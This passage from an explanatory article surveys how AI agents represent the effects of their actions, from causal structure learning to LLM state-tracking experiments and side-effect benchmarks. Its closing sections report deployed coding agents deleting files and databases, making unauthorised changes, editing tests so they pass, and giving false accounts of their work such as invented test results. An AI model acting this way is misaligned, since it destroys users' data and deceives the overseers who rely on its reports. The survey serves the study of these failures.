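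$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s'_j \mid a, s)}{p(s'_j \mid a, s \text{ without } s_i)}\right]$$

If this quantity, the *conditional mutual information*, exceeds a threshold, CDL draws the arrow. Wang and colleagues prove that one such test per arrow is enough if the agent observes the full state, the variables contain no redundant information, their transitions are independent, and some standard assumptions hold.

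In a simulated chemistry task with ten objects that change one another's colours, CDL got at least 99% of the possible arrows right. In a task where a robot arm moved a cube among other objects, it got 90% right, which left about 54 of the 23 × 24 = 552 possible arrows wrong. On familiar states, CDL and models without a sparse structure predicted about equally well. On states unlike the training data, CDL stayed nearly as accurate, while the other models' accuracy fell by 60–90% in some of the more complex cases.

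CDL also sorts the variables in a way that helps an agent detect side effects. Its example is a robot with two doors and a clock. Both doors are *controllable*, because the robot's actions can change them directly or indirectly. An obstacle that the robot can't move but that might block a door is *action-relevant*. The clock is neither, so the planner drops it. CDL keeps door B even if the task involves only door A, and by the same rule it would keep a vase that the robot can break.

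That depends on CDL finding the arrow from the action to the vase. Like the early structure learners, CDL can miss a rare effect, because the conditional mutual information can fall below its threshold. If the robot takes the straight route on half its trips, that value is 0.69 when the vase always breaks there, but only about 0.0035 when it breaks on one straight trip in a hundred. Without the arrow, the vase drops out of the planner's state unless it influences something the robot does control.

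To help find missing arrows, training rewarded the robot arm for reaching states where a model with every arrow predicted better than the sparse one. This raised the share of correct arrows to only 90%, from 89% when the arm chose skills at random. The reward is still useful because it directs the agent towards evidence of influences that its model lacks.

*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on CDL but derives a smaller set of variables for each task. Many tasks require control of only one or a few variables, so the paper considers some of the variables in CDL's set redundant. In the room with the box, the method would drop the vase. It still learns the dynamics before it selects variables for a task, so a designer could calculate a side-effect penalty from that fuller model and use the smaller one only for the delivery.

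## 2022–2026: Language models predicting the effects of actions

Every agent described so far planned with a fixed list of variables, whether a person wrote the list or an algorithm learned it. A large language model, which is a neural network that continues text, has no such list. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, developers have built agents by connecting these models to tools that run commands, edit files or send email. The models' large vocabularies let them describe vases, cracks, puddles and shards, and they can use the word "fridgeon" as soon as somebody defines it.

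A variable is therefore rarely missing altogether, but a fact can still play no part in a decision. Suppose a language model controls the robot with the box. If asked whether the straight route could break the vase, the model can work out that it could. During an ordinary delivery nobody asks, and the text the model generates before acting may never mention the vase. The model may also mention the vase but fail to update its description, or describe it so loosely that "still standing" fits a cracked vase as well as a whole one. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that language models typically lack stable internal representations of the world. Whether a model notices a side effect then depends on which facts it brings in for a given action and whether it updates them.

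### Rewriting the state after every action

STRIPS kept unchanged facts by leaving the rest of its database alone. A language model that writes out the next state has to reproduce every unchanged fact, and it can get any of them wrong. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, had language models do this one action at a time:

1. The model reads a problem in prose and extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question.
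2. For each action, a separate call gives the model the current state and a plain-English description of what each action requires and changes. The model checks that the action is possible, then writes the new state of every object.
3. The model compares the final state with the question.

The ProRAC paper tested its method on three models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. With ProRAC, all three scored 100% on block-stacking problems with at most five actions. A harder benchmark has sequences of up to 19 actions. In one of its domains, GPT-4o answered 45.5% of the questions about effects correctly when it received the whole problem at once, and 91.3% with ProRAC. The method sometimes reduced accuracy. In another domain, GPT-4o-mini fell from 84.6% to 59.6% on the same type of question.

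Wu and Liu matched the remaining errors to three old problems in logic. They linked the frame problem to cases where a model changed facts about objects the action didn't involve, or failed to update facts about objects it did. They linked the ramification problem to missed indirect effects. For example, when a model moved the top block of a stack to the table, it could fail to record that the block underneath now had nothing on it. They linked the qualification problem to cases where a model added a precondition of its own and declared a possible action impossible.

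When a model fails to record an effect of an action, that is a missing influence. A model can also change a fact for no reason, which cannot happen in STRIPS. Both kinds of error can accumulate over a sequence of actions. If each rewrite of the state were independently correct 99% of the time, only about 83% of 19-step sequences would contain no error.

Wu and Liu describe these errors without counting them, so their results don't show which is most common. Their prompts also contained the rules of each domain, so the models had been given the effects they failed to apply. Applying a listed effect is easier than working out what a wide box does to a vase.

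### A guide, a library and ten facts

Dennett's version of the frame problem, in which a robot has to find what is relevant among everything it could consider, is harder to turn into a test. Oka (2025) tried to do so in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, using a single prompt and no worked examples. The model plays a city guide and is given ten facts, including a broken-down car on the street, children playing in the square, free ice cream at a shopping mall, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the guide has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. Later in the prompt, the guide learns that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to catch a train to a museum.

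Oka ran 13 versions of 12 models five times each. Each answer could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update, for a maximum of 60. ChatGPT o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28, and one scored zero every time. Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to give substantial answers to the problem.

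The scoring is too weak for the results to show much. The only grader was ChatGPT-4o, one of the models being tested, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. The prompt also contains no map to check routes against. All the models tested are now old.

Even with perfect scoring, the test would tell us little about side effects. The prompt already contains the ten facts, so the model only has to choose the ones that matter to the visitor's journey. The children in the square may well be irrelevant to a pedestrian's route, but a delivery robot that left them out of its plan for the same reason could run into them.

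### Locks that change in the background

A better test checks an agent's actions against a state the experimenters know. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. An agent running on GPT-4 solved 22%, while a human developer with five minutes per task solved 87%. The agents often lost track of what they had already done. When the researchers supplied a representation of the state, the agent solved 43.9% more tasks. The paper calls these baselines outdated.

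*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) isolated this difficulty in a file system small enough to check completely. The file system has three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. At the start, it sees the state of every lock. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one lock and announces which file changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The whole history stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current state.

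The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either write out reasoning before a command or give the command directly. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a log or report in which the file was locked. With reasoning, the rate fell from 22.8% to 1.4–2.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen3-8B targeted a locked log 112 times without reasoning first. In 106 of those cases, the prompt had last described the file as locked and nothing had switched it since, so most of the violations did not come from losing count of the switches. When asked directly about such unchanged locks on saved prompts, the model almost always answered correctly. It could report that a file was locked but did not act on that fact. Similarly, Dennett's R1 had the bomb's location on record and pulled out the wagon anyway.

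To find out what the reasoning contributed, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts for each model and inserted different text just before the command:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B violation rate | Qwen3.5-9B violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

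Agents given a perfect description of the state still committed many violations. They also attempted more moves, so Qwen3-8B's violations rose from 21 to 32. This is a problem for any remedy that only improves the agent's picture of the world, because representing a fact doesn't prevent a side effect unless the agent's choice of action depends on that fact.

Qwen3-8B made a different error on facts that had changed, applying the persistence assumption even though the text reported the change. When a lock had switched an odd number of times since the prompt last stated its value, the model's direct answers favoured the old value and so were worse than chance. Old notes had a similar effect. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an announced switch locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of these cases if its notes were still in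 the prompt and in 10 if they weren't.

The models' written reasoning also affected their actions. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when using its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning written for an otherwise identical history in which the file was unlocked. Reading such an agent's reasoning is a fair way to check which facts will affect its next command.

The study covers four files and two models from one developer, both far smaller than the leading commercial models. It also tests whether an agent keeps track of changes that somebody announces, but an agent that breaks a vase is not told about the change.

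### World models written by language models

A language model can also write a formal model and leave the planning to an ordinary program. That would restore an explicit list of states and transitions, which a planner could use to compute the penalties from earlier sections. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how good such formal models are in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models to turn written scenarios into stochastic games, which specify the players, the states, each player's actions, the probabilities of the next states and what each player observes.

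For nine simple games the researchers had written a reference model. Each language model tried every game three times, which made 135 attempts. A mechanical audit checked, among other things, that the program ran and the probabilities added up, and 134 passed. The researchers then compared the structure of each with the reference, over the first three moves. *Coverage* is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the generated model that the reference justifies. The score combines them:

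$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{precision}}{\text{coverage} + \text{precision}}$$

The mean was 0.366, and only 28 of the 134 matched the reference exactly. The main error was adding structure. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 added bids the instructions ruled out and expanded a compact reference to 101 states.

A reasonable model can still get a low score. A generated model that contains the whole reference plus an equal amount of extra material would have a coverage of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a score of 0.67. Renaming states doesn't change the score, but splitting or merging them lowers it, even when both versions are reasonable. One of the researchers' own handwritten test models scored 0.68 because it branched more finely than its reference. The language models also had their reasoning switched off in this part, which probably lowered their scores.

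Extra states can still weaken a side-effect penalty, as the arrangements of shards weakened relative reachability. Djaffal and colleagues point out more generally that a planner computes reachability on the model rather than on the situation itself.

Omissions are the greater danger for side effects, and they became common once the scenarios were open-ended. These involved people with conflicting interests, scarce resources or serious consequences, and the researchers compared the generated models with lists of features they expected to find:

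| Language model | Games: mean score | Open-ended: coverage | Open-ended: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Claude Opus 5 did worst on the games and included by far the most in the open-ended scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol did the reverse. For a planner that is supposed to avoid side effects, including too much is probably better than including too little, much as an unnecessary arrow in a Bayesian network only makes a table longer. But this holds only if the additions are true, and the extra bids in the bidding game were false.

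Small changes in the prompt's wording also altered the generated models. In one scenario, a personnel robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager. When the prompt named India as the location, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the prompt specified a Native American setting in the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states for the same complaint. The researchers took only one sample per condition, and no independent annotators have judged whether such differences are justified. The researchers also did not run a planner on any of the generated models, as Madapathi did with learned ones, so it is unknown how much damage the errors would cause.

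### Finishing the task and changing something else

Most agents in use call tools without first writing a formal model. *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted the unauthorised changes that 11 models made in 201 simulated office tasks. Agents made at least one in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of the tasks. All 11 models are older than the current leading ones.

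Much of this came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but there are two such emails. The agents had instructions to ask for clarification in such cases, but in 38.8% of them the agent made a change anyway. The benchmark automatically counts the goal of an ambiguous task as met, which inflates the 12.8% figure. It drops to 4.1% without those tasks.

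The agents could see these side effects, because the prompt contained the entire starting state and every change that the benchmark counts, such as an extra comment on a support ticket, results from a tool call that the agent itself issued. The agents misjudged the limit of the user's permission, so these changes are closest to the registered but unpenalised case.

An agent with command-line access can do damage that isn't explicit in any single command. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term *harmful success* for runs in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also causes harm, such as by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It points out that the apparent success may reassure the user, so nobody looks for the damage.

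### What deployed agents deleted

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for instance by inventing test results. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

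The 68% suggests that agents often fail to notice damage even after causing it, though an agent may also notice the damage and not mention it. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how often agents cause harm.

One agent tried to delete a file whose name was a tilde (~). The command line treats an unprotected tilde as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. This is a missing influence because the command had an effect that the agent's plan didn't include. Another agent erased a file and then reported that "No problems occurred", so it had not registered the loss even afterwards. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it examined. It also describes an agent that crashed a whole program by importing a package without checking that the environment supported it.

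Other agents evidently registered the change and went ahead. Several edited a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program, and they wrote those edits themselves, so they can't have missed the change. Another agent deleted files it had been asked to archive, and it must have registered the deletion even if it misunderstood the request.

News reports from 2026 are harder to classify. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data. By this account, the agent did not foresee the loss of live data, though it may have correctly predicted that its command would wipe a database. This resembles the merged states described in the first section, because the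 agent treated two different situations as the same.

Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologized. The apology shows that the agent could describe the loss afterward. It fits either explanation of what came before, since a language model can produce an apology as soon as somebody points out the damage.

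In a third case, an agent deleted 48,000 files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent was allegedly Claude Code and that the deletion took 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. Deleting a junction's contents can remove files stored elsewhere, an indirect effect like the spoon that moves with the cup. If junctions were the cause, the agent probably failed to register this effect.

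Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. These details don't show whether the agent predicted the loss.

### Showing the agent what its command changed

Zhong and colleagues attribute many of these cases to a lack of information. The text of a command doesn't reliably show which files it will change, and neither the agent nor the user sees a list of the changes afterwards. Their remedy changes the filesystem without changing the language model. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier state.

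In the room with the vase, the agent could discover a missing influence by looking afterwards, but by then the vase was broken. Staging avoids this problem for files, because the old version still exists when the agent looks. It doesn't help with effects outside the filesystem, such as leaking a password, which can't be undone.

The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent had the same information about what had changed, but it took the changes to be part of the job. The filesystem kept those changes staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and needed fewer decisions from the user.
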